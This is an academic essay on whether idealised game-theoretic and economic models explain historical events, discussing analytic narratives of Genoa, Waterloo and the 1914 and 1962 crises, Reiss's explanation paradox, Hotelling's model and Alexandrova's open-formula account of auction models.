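It is also unclear which premise serves as the general law. Mongin considers the equilibrium concept and, where parameters can vary, the game itself. Both can be stated in universal terms, but he leaves open whether either resembles a law of nature. This matters because one can deduce from a game only that a certain set of strategies is an equilibrium. To deduce that people acted that way, one must also assume that people in such situations play equilibrium strategies, which is an empirical claim and often false.

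Comparative statics would strengthen the explanation, because the model would then have to account for a change as well as a state. But Mongin finds that the studies use them less than one might expect. Greif and Rosenthal, and Mongin himself in his work on Waterloo, mostly look for parameter values under which a given equilibrium exists, without working out what happens across the full range of values. That is a serious shortcoming by the standard of Levi and Weingast, who made testable comparative statics part of the definition of an analytic narrative.

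Mongin divides the empirical test into three questions. Does the equilibrium resemble what historians have found about the outcome? Do their findings about the case support the model's assumptions? Do findings about other cases also support those assumptions?

The question about resemblance is easier to answer well for one commander's decision than for a century of clan politics, but a model of a single decision may stay so close to the historians' accounts that it adds little. Another danger is circular reasoning, as the case of Waterloo shows. On 17 June 1815, the day after beating the Prussians, Napoleon sent Marshal Grouchy away with a large detachment, and then had to fight Wellington without it. The surviving evidence doesn't settle whether Napoleon ordered Grouchy to chase the Prussians or to keep them away from Wellington. In Mongin's game the equilibrium is to keep the two armies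 apart, and he uses this to support the view that Napoleon ordered it. That may be a sensible use of a model, but the order can't then also count as a historical fact that the equilibrium matches.

A model's assumptions about preferences are the hardest to support with evidence from the case itself. The podestà game has seven possible outcomes, which a player could rank in 5,040 different ways even without ties, and no archive will hold enough evidence to rule out all but one. Mongin recommends looking beyond the episode. Napoleon's choices in June 1815 reveal little about his attitude to risk, so it helps to look at his earlier career, which was full of bold and mostly lucky gambles.

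Without independent evidence for an assumption, we may believe it only because it yields the right outcome. Greif, for example, assumes that a clan weighed the benefits of ruling Genoa against the cost of defending it from outsiders, but Mongin says the sparse historical record contains no independent evidence that it did.

Monika Nalepa's study of the end of communism in Eastern Europe does better. She asks why democrats in some countries kept their promise not to ban former communists from public office. She argues that the secret police had infiltrated the democratic opposition, so measures against former communists might have hurt the democrats too, and only the communists knew how badly. The communists compromised in Poland and Hungary, where infiltration was deeper, but not in Czechoslovakia. They also began negotiating earlier in Poland and Hungary than in Czechoslovakia. This timing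 is a separate fact that fits the idea that the Polish and Hungarian communists thought they had a strong bargaining position.

An assumption that fits some cases may also fit others badly. Frank Zagare, a political scientist who uses game theory to study diplomatic crises, has applied one three-player game to four episodes between 1879 and 1914. The game assumes that a state may join the challenger if its ally fails to support it. Mongin notes that this threat was plausible in the earlier episodes but hardly in July 1914, when France would have had to threaten Britain with joining Germany.

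### Revealed or posited preferences

Zagare argued in 2025 that in many analytic narratives the researcher chooses the players' preferences in the wrong way. The researcher builds a game for one episode, infers from the players' actions what they must have wanted, and offers the game with these preferences as the explanation. Zagare thinks this verges on tautology, because a model built from the facts is almost certain to fit them. His example is Harrison Wagner's game of the Cuban missile crisis, which Wagner used to deduce what must have been true for Khrushchev to send the missiles and for Kennedy to respond with a blockade.

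Zagare adds that a choice may not reveal a preference. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary avoided every attempt at mediation. Jack Levy concluded that its leaders preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, but William Jannen argued that they did not believe Russia would intervene.

Some invented numbers show how much these readings differ. Suppose Austria values a local war against Serbia at 10 and a negotiated peace at 4. If Austria is certain that Russia will intervene, attacking makes sense only if Austria values a continental war above 4 and so prefers it to peace. If Austria puts the chance of intervention at 10%, attacking makes sense as long as it values a continental war above −50, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The same attack is therefore consistent with Austria preferring a continental war to peace or regarding one as a catastrophe.

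Zagare prefers to posit preferences, starting from a general model with plausible assumptions about what players want and then checking whether behaviour agrees with its equilibria. Bates and colleagues advise nearly the opposite, warning against off-the-shelf models unless they clearly improve the explanation. Mongin regards the two methods as complementary, because observed choices are too few, and general assumptions too vague, to determine a preference ranking on their own.

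### Three crises in one game

In Zagare's general model, a Challenger can accept the status quo or make a demand, and a Defender can then concede, respond in kind or escalate. After a response in kind, the Challenger can settle for a limited conflict or escalate, and if it escalates, the Defender can give way or fight an all-out war. Zagare assumes that both sides would rather win than lose, and prefer to do either at the lowest level of conflict. He leaves open which threats each side would carry out, and neither side knows this about the other.

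| Crisis | Challenger | Defender's reply | Challenger's next step | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bosnia, 1908–09 | Austria-Hungary, which annexes Bosnia | Russia concedes | None needed | Russia accepts the annexation |
| July 1914 | Austria-Hungary, which attacks Serbia | Russia mobilises partially | Escalates | All-out war |
| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet Union, which installs missiles | United States blockades Cuba | Holds back | Limited conflict and a bargain |

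The difference between 1914 and 1962 depends on whether the Challenger, having met resistance, expects the Defender to fight. Suppose the Challenger values winning by escalation at 10, a limited conflict at 4 and all-out war at −5. If the chance that the Defender will fight is *q*, escalating is worth 10 × (1 − *q*) − 5 × *q*, or 10 − 15*q*. This is more than the 4 from a limited conflict only if *q* is below 0.4.

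The historical evidence about beliefs broadly fits the model. Austrian leaders took the Russian mobilisation as a sign that Russia would go no further. Khrushchev had expected the Americans not to react forcefully, but after the blockade he became convinced that keeping the missiles would mean war. On 25 October he proposed to the Soviet leadership that they withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to attack Cuba.

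This improves on building a new game for each crisis, because the moves and most of the preferences stay fixed, so evidence could contradict them. A Challenger who clearly expected the Defender to fight but still escalated when a limited conflict was available would count against the model. Khrushchev's change of mind is also a separate fact from the settlement that followed. Still, Zagare chose the three crises knowing how each had ended, and his model has an equilibrium that matches each ending.

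He also needs evidence about beliefs to decide which equilibrium applies. Russia's concession over Bosnia is consistent with all three equilibria he considers plausible for these crises. He chooses the one in which the Defender never resists, partly because it is simpler and partly because Russian ministers knew how weak their country was after its defeat by Japan in 1905 and did not doubt that Austria was serious. Elster asked for this kind of evidence, and *Analytic Narratives* said it could do without it.

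The model fits what leaders did in 1914 better than what they believed. In the equilibrium that Zagare selects, a Defender who is unwilling to fight sometimes bluffs by responding in kind, just often enough to leave a determined Challenger undecided (in the numerical example, *q* would be exactly 0.4). The Challenger then escalates with some probability less than 1. But the Austrian leaders Zagare describes were not undecided, because they did not take the threat of Russian intervention seriously. The same equilibrium also allows a negotiated settlement or a quick Austrian victory, so the war does not follow from it. The German government, unlike Austria's, came to expect Russia to fight once Russia mobilised, and so urged restraint on Vienna. If Austria had acted on that belief, the model would have implied a limited conflict, as in Cuba. Zagare's explanation of the war therefore depends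 on the historical judgement that Vienna's belief mattered rather than Berlin's.

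## Can a model with false assumptions explain anything?

Haywood, Greif and Zagare all used assumptions they knew to be false. If a false account can't tell us why something happened, none of their models explains anything, however well its equilibrium fits. Yet many economists and political scientists think that such models do explain. Reiss (2012), in *The explanation paradox*, set out the difficulty as three claims that are all widely held:

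- Economic models are false.
- Economic models nevertheless explain.
- Only true accounts explain.

Three claims about idealised models can't all be true: the models are false, they explain, and only true accounts explain. Reiss examined the usual ways of giving up one of the claims, found that none works, and concluded that the paradox is genuine. The debate is about economics, but the models in question are mostly idealised rational-choice models, so it also applies to game-theoretic models of clans and generals.

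### Two shops on a street

Reiss's main example is a model the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1929. Two shops sell the same product on a straight street, and customers are spread evenly along it. Every customer buys one unit, whatever the price, from the shop where the price plus the cost of the trip is lower. The shops choose their locations and then their prices. Hotelling concluded that they would move close together. He used this result to explain why business districts are so concentrated, why brands of cider taste so similar and why the Democratic and Republican parties resemble each other.

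In an invented example, the street is one mile long, the product costs nothing to make, and a one-mile trip costs 1. The shops start at opposite ends, and the left-hand shop considers moving a quarter of a mile inward.

| Position of the left-hand shop | Cost of a trip | Its share of customers | Its price | Its profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At its end of the street | Either rule below | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
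| A quarter-mile in | Proportional to distance | 54% | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| A quarter-mile in | Proportional to distance squared | 54% | 0.81 | 0.44 |

When the cost of a trip is proportional to distance, as Hotelling assumed, a shop gains by moving closer to its rival. When the cost grows with the square of the distance, the shop loses by moving closer, because a price cut wins more customers the closer the shops are, so the move starts a price war. Both shops then do best to stay at the ends. Alexandrova and Northcott (2013) argue in *It's just a feeling* that if we had really understood why shops cluster, such a small and seemingly unimportant change should not reverse the result.

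Hotelling's result has other weaknesses. Even with proportional costs, no pair of prices is an equilibrium when the shops are close together but not in the same place, because each shop can win every customer by slightly undercutting the other. *How fictional accounts can explain* (Sugden 2012) adds that the result fails with more than two firms. This makes it a poor explanation of why ciders are so alike, though it might still explain why the two American parties are.

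### Friedman and the test of prediction

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman argued that critics should look at a theory's predictions instead of its assumptions. We can predict an expert billiard player's shots by treating him as if he worked out the angles with a formula, although he does no such calculation. Friedman thought that economists could likewise treat firms as if they maximised profits, because firms that fall far short of this go out of business. According to Lehtinen (2013), Friedman became known as a champion of unrealistic assumptions.

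Friedman's argument is strongest when it is about approximation. The law for bodies falling in a vacuum works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather, though the assumption that there is no air is false for both. We find out when the error is small enough by comparing the law's predictions with actual falls.

But a successful prediction need not explain anything. The formula predicts the billiard shot, but years of practice explain it. In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's advice to buying a used car after a test drive without letting a mechanic open the bonnet. The drive is good evidence of how the car will perform on similar roads. On very different roads the engine's condition matters, and we should also be able to use an explanatory model to work out what would have happened in different conditions.

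Friedman's test is also harder to pass than it seems. Physicists can justify assuming frictionless planes because the theories that use them keep producing successful predictions and interventions. Alexandrova and Northcott think the idealisations of economics lack this record of success. Northcott (2021), in *Economic theory and empirical science*, argues that economists invest too much in orthodox theory. Authors who already know how an episode ended can pass the test only by predicting other facts about it, as Greif did with Pisa.

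### Isolating one cause

The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill thought that economic theory could be true of tendencies even when it was wrong about what happens in actual markets. A tendency is what a cause contributes, whether or not other causes outweigh it. For example, gravity pulls down on a balloon even while it rises.

A model could reveal a tendency, as an experiment can. Cartwright (2007), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, compares economic models to Galileo's experiments with rolling balls. Galileo made his plane as smooth as he could because he wanted to remove the effect of friction, so the roughness of real slopes is no objection to his experiment. Cartwright's earlier work uses the term "capacity" for the stable power that such an experiment reveals.

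Mäki, in *On a paradox of truth*, uses this idea to argue that an economic model can contain false assumptions and still be true about the few things it is about. A modeller assumes away other influences that an experimenter would control physically. Hotelling's street has only one dimension, so if positions on it stand for the sourness of cider, the model leaves out every other difference between ciders. Different parts of a model also have different functions. The Phillips machine, for instance, represents flows of money by water running through plastic tanks. The quantity and speed of the water represent something, but its wetness doesn't, so the model isn't wrong just because money isn't wet. Similarly, astronomers who treat planets as points don't restrict their theory to planets without size.

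Cartwright's comparison also shows how the defence can fail. She warns that some unrealistic assumptions are totally misleading, and may be hard to avoid given the nature of economic theory. Economics has few general principles from which to derive results, so modellers have to add a lot of structure, and much of it doesn't remove a disturbance. Reiss points out that assuming travel costs are proportional to distance doesn't remove their influence. Mäki replies that the assumption does remove some things, such as the cost of loading and unloading. But assuming that costs rise with the square of distance also leaves out loading costs, and it gives the opposite result. A modeller has to assume some relation between travel costs and distance, and none is a neutral baseline like the frictionless plane that Galileo could approach.

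Alexandrova and Northcott don't think this rules out isolation in principle, but they object that the evidence for it is missing. If a model had isolated a stable tendency, we could combine that tendency with our knowledge of other causes to predict results, as we can with the tendency Galileo isolated. Instead, experimenters quickly find that causal claims taken from a model fail under disturbances the modeller did not include.

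Mäki would say that this confuses whether a model is true with whether we can tell that it is. He defends only the possibility that models are true, and he is right that our difficulty in recognising a true model doesn't make it false. But someone who wants to know why two particular ciders taste alike needs to know more than that Hotelling's model might be true of them. Reiss (2013), in *The explanation paradox redux*, similarly complains that realists such as Mäki and Hausman have given no criterion for telling which of a model's claims to take seriously and which to ignore.

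In a later Oxford lecture, *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, Cartwright (2025) argues that economics can be exact only in "small worlds". A real setting is a small world if economists know how to treat every factor that affects the phenomenon and how to calculate their combined effect. Most settings are not small worlds. For example, people sometimes act from commitment to others, which the economist Amartya Sen thinks no preference ranking captures. Outside small worlds, Cartwright proposes a more modest use of exact results, in which economists restate them as tendencies and combine them with knowledge from other fields.

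One of Cartwright's examples is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors judge independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, then a majority vote is more likely to be right in a larger jury. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a jury of three and about 98% of the time in a jury of 101. Later versions relax some of the assumptions, for instance by requiring only that the jurors' average probability of being right be above one half. Cartwright would take a much vaguer lesson to the real world, that democracy is good at finding the truth.

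But even a vague tendency holds only under certain conditions. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a 101-member jury is right only about 2% of the time, and a larger jury does even worse. To use the theorem to explain a good decision by an actual assembly, we would need some evidence about its members.

### Which falsehoods matter?

Hausman (2013), in *Paradox postponed*, argues that a problem arises only if a model explains an outcome even though it is not approximately true, fails to identify the outcome's causes, and misdescribes how they produced it. He sees no reason in Reiss's article to believe that any model does this. A model can explain an outcome if its relevant assumptions hold in that case, however false its other assumptions are. By this standard, Haywood's false assumption about bombing damage is harmless, but his assumption about what Bradley knew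 is not, because it is part of the model's explanation of why Bradley held his troops in place.

*Do fictions explain?* reaches a similar conclusion about models that misrepresent what kinds of things exist. Such a model can explain a system's behaviour if it correctly identifies what that behaviour depends on, but explaining why the dependence holds is a separate task. Greif's model, for example, treats each clan as one player. If peace in Genoa depended on the Emperor's threat, the model could explain why peace ended when the threat faded. But it might not explain why the clans responded to the threat as they did, since that may have had a lot to do with quarrels and loyalties inside each clan.

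Hausman and another critic, Menno Rol, expect an explanatory model's result to hold when its inessential assumptions are changed. Reiss objects that the results of economic models almost never survive the right kinds of change. Hausman can accept this and still be right about what explaining requires. That would resolve the paradox, but many models would no longer count as explanations, except where someone has shown that the relevant assumptions hold.

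### Explaining by resemblance

Sugden, an economist, accepts that models are false and that they explain, but rejects the claim that only true accounts explain. In his view, a model describes an imaginary world, and we learn from the model by comparing that world with ours. If the two worlds show similar effects, we have some reason to think the causes are similar too.

Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a well-known example. Schelling placed two groups of people on a checkerboard and let them move if too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group. Even if everyone is content with a third of their neighbours being like them, the board tends to separate into large blocks. Real cities are segregated as well. Sugden describes two inferences that one might draw from such a match:

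- Mild preferences produce segregation in the model, and real cities are segregated, so there is some reason to believe that such preferences are at work in real cities.
- Mild preferences produce segregation in the model, and both the preferences and the segregation exist in real cities, so there is some reason to believe that the preferences cause the segregation.

The inference from the preferences and the segregation together is much safer, because it uses independent evidence that people have the preferences.

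Sugden's best argument is that this kind of match is hard to achieve. Anyone who has tried to build a simple model within the profession's usual constraints knows that most attempts don't reproduce the pattern. A success is therefore surprising, which gives the inference some force. Our confidence in the inference should grow with the similarity between the model world and the real one. One aspect of similarity is credibility. A model world is credible if it could be real, given what we know about how the world works. Sugden does not think credibility is sufficient, or even necessary, for a model to be explanatory.

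Sugden admits that people differ in how similar they judge a model to be to the real world. An economist who believes that people mostly decide as rational-choice theory describes will find a rational-choice model more convincing than an economist who thinks they rely on rules of thumb. Sugden accepts that the model may therefore explain something to one of them and not to the other, and he is inclined to call explanatoriness a psychological notion. Reiss objects that this leaves unanswered what makes the models explanatory.

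Generalising from model cities to real ones is also a problem. The conference abstract *Sugden on Economic Models* argues that this would be legitimate only if both belonged to one natural kind, and that they don't, because the causes in a model are only representations of causes. Since real cities are segregated, as cities of Schelling's type are, we can only guess that real cities are of that type. This may be a good hypothesis, but differences in income or discrimination by landlords would also produce segregation.

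Sugden finally appeals to the record of the research community. He argues that its judgements deserve trust if it has often discovered regularities that were unexpected but predictable. This standard is sensible, but it brings us back to Friedman's test, which Alexandrova and Northcott think these models have mostly failed.

### Models with other purposes

Perhaps the models don't explain actual events because economists use them for something else. Grüne-Yanoff (2013) argues in *Genuineness resolved* that some economic models may be true, and that many are intended only as how-possibly explanations. Schelling's board works very well as a how-possibly explanation. It shows that a city could become sharply segregated without anyone wanting it to, so we can't infer strong prejudice from segregation alone.

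Reiss does not count this as explaining economic phenomena, however much we learn from it. Mäki disagrees, because he thinks that a correct how-possibly account already contains relevant information about how the world works, and that empirical research can turn it into an account of what actually happened. They mostly disagree about the word "explain". Neither thinks that Schelling's checkerboard model alone shows why a city such as Chicago is segregated.

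Sugden objects that economics as a whole surely aims to explain. If simple models such as Hotelling's don't explain, he asks, what do the more complicated models built from them add that makes them explanatory? Alexandrova and Northcott answer that the explanation comes from a causal hypothesis tested by experiment, not from the model that may have inspired it.

In *Economics: Between Prediction and Criticism* (2018), the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler describe how a model can also expose a weakness in an argument without predicting anything. Suppose someone argues that competition guarantees variety because each seller will want to stand out. In Hotelling's calculation with proportional costs, competing sellers gain by becoming more alike, so the conclusion doesn't follow from competition alone. The calculation with squared costs is a counterexample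 to the opposite claim, that competition makes products the same. Both models are useful as counterexamples, although they can't both be true of the same street.

False assumptions matter least when a model is used as a counterexample, because a counterexample only has to be possible. But a merely possible case refutes only a claim about every conceivable market, and the person who said that competition brings variety may have been talking about actual ones. To show that they are wrong about cider, the critic has to show that cider makers are in something like Hotelling's position. Refuting a bad explanation of segregation or of a lost convoy also doesn't give us a good one.

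### Why do the models feel explanatory?

Alexandrova and Northcott argue that the models don't explain anything under any of the main philosophical theories of explanation. In their view, because the models are false, they don't identify actual causes. They also don't contain well-supported laws or unify different phenomena in the way that some philosophers think explanations should. If they offer mathematical explanations, those would still need empirical confirmation, which is usually missing.

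The authors also describe how economists come to believe that a model has explained something. When two petrol stations across the road from each other start a price war, someone remarks that this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the price war seems explained, although the only explanation offered is a vague similarity. Designing a real auction is different because mistakes are costly and obvious, and the authors report that careful designers don't rely on the models alone.

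If the models don't explain, we need to know why so many intelligent people feel that they do. Alexandrova and Northcott suggest several reasons. A model can make an outcome less surprising, which is easy to confuse with finding its cause. People are good at inventing reasons after the fact. Economists also learn to see the world in terms of their models, and there is evidence that the more game theory people study, the more they see social interactions as games. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that the "aha" feeling evolved to make us form theories, much as orgasm evolved to make us reproduce. Alexandrova and Northcott add that the feeling doesn't prove we have found an explanation, just as an orgasm doesn't prove that reproduction has occurred.

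Rosenberg (2025), in *Solving the explanation paradox*, offers a single cause for the sense of understanding that rational-choice models give us. Humans explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Rosenberg reviews research in anthropology, neuroscience and developmental psychology, and argues that evolution built this habit into us because our early ancestors needed it. Rational-choice models start from expectations and preferences, so they trigger the same sense of understanding, even where reasoning about beliefs and desires no longer works well.

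This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a given model is wrong, because correct explanations that cite beliefs and desires would feel convincing for the same reason. Khrushchev's fear of war, for instance, probably helps to explain why he offered to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Rosenberg's argument is more damaging to models that attribute beliefs and desires to a clan, a firm or a whole class of voters.

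Rosenberg's theory and the one about training also predict different things. If the feeling comes from an ability that all humans share, sociologists and historians should have it about as strongly as economists do, but if it comes from studying economics, they should have it less. Alexandrova and Northcott ask how other social scientists react, and say that nobody knows.

Reiss replies that they beg the question by assuming that explanations must be causal. He sketches an instrumentalist account as an alternative, but finds that economic models fail to explain on that account too, so he thinks the paradox survives. The charge of begging the question has some force for economic theory in general, but less when the question is why a civil war broke out in 1164, because someone who asks that usually wants to know what caused it.

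### Explanation without causes

Some explanations don't cite a cause. A mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three, and nothing she does could change that. The philosopher Marc Lange calls this explanation by constraint. *Explanatory pluralism in political science* (2025) argues that political scientists should value such explanations more, at a time when journals increasingly reward evidence of causal effects. *Theory before method* (2026) also opposes that trend.

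The 2025 article treats an explanation as an answer to an open question. An explanation is causal if it relies on a relationship between two separate things, both of which could have been otherwise. It is an explanation by constraint if the outcome could not have been otherwise. For example, John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. This explains why Haywood's game about Avranches must have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The proof doesn't depend on any idealisation about the two generals, but it also doesn't explain anything either of them did.

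A constraint can explain a particular event if the event is a failure to do something impossible, as with the strawberries. Economics has a similar case. A country can't for long combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and control over its own interest rates. If it cuts rates to stimulate the economy, investors borrow there and lend abroad, and the currency falls. In September 1992 Britain was trying to hold the pound within a fixed band while capital moved freely, but it needed lower interest rates because of a recession. The constraint explains why Britain could not have all three. It doesn't explain why Britain gave up the fixed exchange rate, or why it did so on 16 September. France was under similar pressure that month and kept the franc in the same exchange-rate system.

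The explanation may still be causal. Ross argues in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences* that many constraints are causes. For example, a blood clot that forms in a leg vein can travel to the lungs but not to the liver, because of where the veins lead. The veins constrain the clot's path, but they also count as a cause by Woodward's test of intervention, because changing their route would change where the clot ends up. Likewise, Britain could have cut interest rates and kept the pound in its band if it had had capital controls, so the free movement of capital made a difference to the outcome.

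Equilibrium explanation is closer to the games in this dispute. The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced it for cases where many different causal histories would have led to the same outcome. The standard example is the nearly equal number of males and females in many species. If males become rare, parents who produce sons have more grandchildren, so sons become more common until the numbers balance. We can explain the balance without knowing the history of any particular population.

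The economist Timur Kuran's account of public opinion has a similar structure. People who privately disagree with the prevailing view keep quiet while open dissenters are few. If a handful speak up, others punish them, and they fall silent or disappear. The public consensus therefore returns after small disturbances, even if many people privately dislike it. But if the number of open dissenters passes a threshold, public opinion shifts quickly to a new consensus.

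An equilibrium explanation in Sober's sense requires a process that returns the system to equilibrium. The convoy to Lae sailed once, and neither commander could adjust his choice after seeing the result. The equilibrium of Haywood's game is therefore not an explanation of this kind, because nothing would have corrected a commander who reasoned differently.

The long peace under the podestà is a better candidate. If the clans' incentives really did restore order after each quarrel, we could explain why the peace lasted without tracing every quarrel, but those incentives would not explain why Genoa adopted the system in 1194. *Explanatory pluralism in political science* concedes that such explanations never account for the precise outcome of a particular case. It also classes comparative statics as causal explanation, so Greif's claim that the fading of the Emperor's threat led to war has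 to meet the standard for causal explanations. Even for the lasting peace, the mathematics proves only that clans with certain payoffs would keep returning to it. We need archival evidence to tell whether the Genoese clans had those payoffs.

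## What does it mean for a model to supply only categories for causal hypotheses?

Even if only tested causal hypotheses explain anything, as Alexandrova and Northcott hold, a model can still help someone find such a hypothesis. Anna Alexandrova worked out how in several papers from 2008 and 2009. *Making Models Count* gives the general account, which covers idealised deductive models in biology as well as the social sciences. *What Experimental Economics Teaches Us About Models* (Alexandrova 2008) develops the account in response to a book on economic experiments by the philosopher Francesco Guala, with a simple auction game as the main example.

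### Two auction rules

Two people want the same painting, and each submits a bid without seeing the other's. The higher bid wins. Under the first-price rule the winner pays her own bid, and under the second-price rule she pays the loser's bid. In the standard model each bidder knows her own value, which is what the painting is worth to her. All she knows about her rival's value is that it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. She wants the highest average gain, and the bidders' strategies form an equilibrium.

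Take the first-price rule, and suppose the rival always bids half of her value. Her bid is then equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, so a bid of *b* dollars (up to 50) beats it with probability *b*/50. A bidder with value *v* who wins gains *v* − *b*, so her average gain is

*(b ÷ 50) × (v − b).*

Since *b* and *v* − *b* always add up to *v*, their product is largest when they are equal, which means that *b* is half of *v*. Bidding half is therefore the best reply to a rival who bids half, and the two strategies are an equilibrium. For a bidder who values the painting at $60, the possibilities include these:

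| Bid | Chance of winning | Gain if she wins | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 40% | $40 | $16 |
| $30 | 60% | $30 | $18 |
| $40 | 80% | $20 | $16 |
| $60 | 100% | $0 | $0 |

Under the second-price rule, her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. If the rival bids $40, any higher bid gets her the painting for $40, a $20 gain that she would miss by bidding below $40. If the rival bids $80, she can win only by paying $80 for something worth $60 to her. A bid of $60 therefore wins exactly when winning is profitable. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid their full values.

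In the model, changing the rule from second-price to first-price cuts every bid in half. This suggests the hypothesis that the first-price rule causes people to bid less than their value. Alexandrova argues that the conditions under which such a hypothesis holds are often not the model's assumptions.

### Why the assumptions are a poor list of conditions

Assumptions can be too abstract to apply directly. The model assumes that bidders can't see each other's bids, but it doesn't specify which software would hide them. Alexandrova mentions that even a blinking computer screen can give information away.

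Rational-choice models can also be incomplete, even as abstract descriptions. Economists describe people in terms of preferences and beliefs, which depend on things that psychologists and biologists study. Something economics has no term for, such as a bidder's fever, could therefore change the outcome.

A causal claim can also hold where one of the model's assumptions is false. The model assumes perfectly rational bidders who play equilibrium strategies. But a bidder who has never heard of an equilibrium can see that she gains nothing by paying the full amount the item is worth to her, so she will probably bid less under the first-price rule.

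Finally, some assumptions may be impossible to satisfy. In the model, for instance, a value can be any number between 0 and 100, to any number of decimal places, and it isn't obvious that anyone values a painting so precisely. Alexandrova regards this as the most controversial possibility, and warns against concluding that an assumption can't be true just because it is mathematical. She thinks the other three problems do occur when economists apply their models.

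The hypothesis that the first-price rule lowers the bids of people who aren't perfectly rational does not simply follow from the model. Guala makes the related point that if an experiment satisfied every assumption, we would already know the result and have no reason to run it.

How much the assumptions matter depends on how precise the hypothesis is. Suppose the bidders dislike risk, so that a gain of four dollars is only twice as good to them as a gain of one. In equilibrium they bid two thirds of their value, as do three bidders who don't mind risk. The hypothesis that people bid half their value is therefore true only under narrow conditions, but the less precise hypothesis that they bid less than their value holds in both cases.

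### A sentence with a blank in it

Alexandrova concludes that a model is best read as an open formula:

*In a situation x, which may or may not include conditions C, feature F causes behaviour B.*

In the auction model, F is the first-price rule, B is bidding below one's value, and C includes all the assumptions used in the derivation. The letter x is a blank, like "he" in "he was taller than Napoleon" when nobody has said who "he" is. That sentence isn't true or false until someone supplies a name.

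"Somebody was taller than Napoleon" implies that at least one such person existed. Alexandrova and Northcott point out in *Progress in Economics* that an open formula, by contrast, leaves open whether there is any situation in which F causes B. The words "may or may not" weaken it further, since F might cause B only under conditions that aren't in the model.

They describe three steps from a model to an explanation. The first is to pick a feature F and a behaviour B from the model. The second is to fill in x, the kind of situation, which turns the formula into a causal hypothesis such as "at this auction house, where most bidders are dealers buying for themselves, the first-price rule causes bids below value". The last and hardest step is to confirm the hypothesis by finding or building a setting in which F does cause B. The auction house could assign the two rules to its sales at random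 and compare the bids. In a laboratory, experimenters can decide what the item is worth to each participant and see directly whether she bids less than that.

The evidence has to come from outside the model because the derivation no longer covers the hypothesis. Successful de-idealisation allows a model to support claims about the world, as would knowledge of a stable tendency. But if someone drops the assumption of perfect rationality and adds that the bidders are dealers, nobody has derived the resulting hypothesis. Alexandrova and Northcott call this a trade-off because we are free to choose the conditions but lose the guarantee that the result holds under them. They think we usually have to accept this, because neither de-idealisation nor knowledge of stable tendencies is likely to be available in many economic cases.

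Guala says that experimenters test whether certain elements of a model are accurate enough for a given situation. Alexandrova finds this too vague, because nobody has a good account of "accurate enough". She also finds it too strong, because it assumes that the model represents the experiment, and philosophers disagree about what representation is. We can find out whether the first-price rule lowers bids at an auction house without settling that disagreement.

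The talk of categories comes from Alexandrova and Northcott's *Progress in Economics*. They say that for Charles Plott, an economist who ran experiments for the US spectrum auctions, models were heuristics "generating categories in terms of which to start the design process". Northcott similarly writes that auction theory contributed some useful initial ideas and categories. In the auction example, the categories include "first-price rule", "private value" and "bidding below value". A researcher can use them to decide what to vary and what to measure.

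On the open-formula account, a model can do more than supply categories if someone has de-idealised it or shown that it describes a stable tendency. The stronger claim that economic models typically don't explain also depends on people having rarely done either. One could therefore accept the account and still believe that a particular model does more than supply categories.

### What this means for analytic narratives

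Alexandrova turned to historical studies in *When Analytic Narratives Explain* (2009). She asks when we are justified in thinking that an analytic narrative provides a good explanation, criticises the existing criteria, proposes her own and addresses Elster's critique. According to the *Annotated Bibliography* of the Narrative Science project at the London School of Economics, she holds that we can't expect analytic narratives to explain the events they are about, and that they are mainly useful for constructing hypotheses that may explain them. The bibliography also notes that she discusses only the model, not what the narrative contributes.

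Her 2008 account already suggests a problem with two of the five questions that *Analytic Narratives* sets for judging its own work. One is whether the assumptions fit the facts. But the causal hypothesis may be true even if some assumptions are false. It may also be false when all the assumptions seem to fit, because something outside the model interfered. The other question is whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions, which matters less if the hypothesis we end up testing has different conditions from the model.

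On this account, Elster's objection that people can't calculate as well as the models assume isn't decisive if the hypothesis doesn't require perfect calculation. But his demand for evidence about beliefs becomes hard to avoid, because many of the hypotheses one can draw from these games are about what somebody feared or expected.

### Filling in the blank for Genoa

Greif's first game, about the two clans before 1164, yields this open formula:

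*In a situation x, which may or may not include two unified clans, joint piracy and equilibrium strategies, the fading of an outside threat causes rival clans to go to war.*

This doesn't yet say anything about Genoa. One way to close it is:

*In Genoa in 1164, when the city had many trading privileges and neither clan had enough arms to deter the other, the Emperor's troubles in Germany caused the clans to go to war.*

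The closed hypothesis leaves out joint piracy, for which there is little evidence, and doesn't require the clans to have played equilibrium strategies. It could be true even if Greif's game describes the city poorly. Finding an equilibrium of the game for every stage of the story wouldn't guarantee that the hypothesis is true.

To support this hypothesis, a historian would need to show that the clans' leaders heard about the Emperor's troubles before they began to fight, and that they took the news to mean he would stay away for some time. Showing that the troubles and the fighting both happened in 1164 isn't enough. If the fighting began before the news arrived, the hypothesis is false.

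The historian would also need reason to think the clans would have kept the peace if the threat had continued. A record of an earlier attack that one clan called off because it feared the Emperor would be excellent evidence. If the sources instead described a killing that set off a round of revenge, that would suggest the clans might have gone to war anyway.

Other cities could help, but Levi and Weingast warn that the traditional methods of choosing cases, which look for two that are as similar or as different as possible, fail when more than one cause is relevant. Greif's account has at least two causes. The growth of privileges made the city more worth fighting for, and the fading of the threat made it easier to hold. Two comparison cities would help to separate these causes, one that lost an outside threat while it had few privileges and one that gained many privileges while the threat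 continued. Researchers could instead use process tracing, which means following a single case step by step to see how one event led to the next. This doesn't require a matching city, but it needs good records of what people knew and when.

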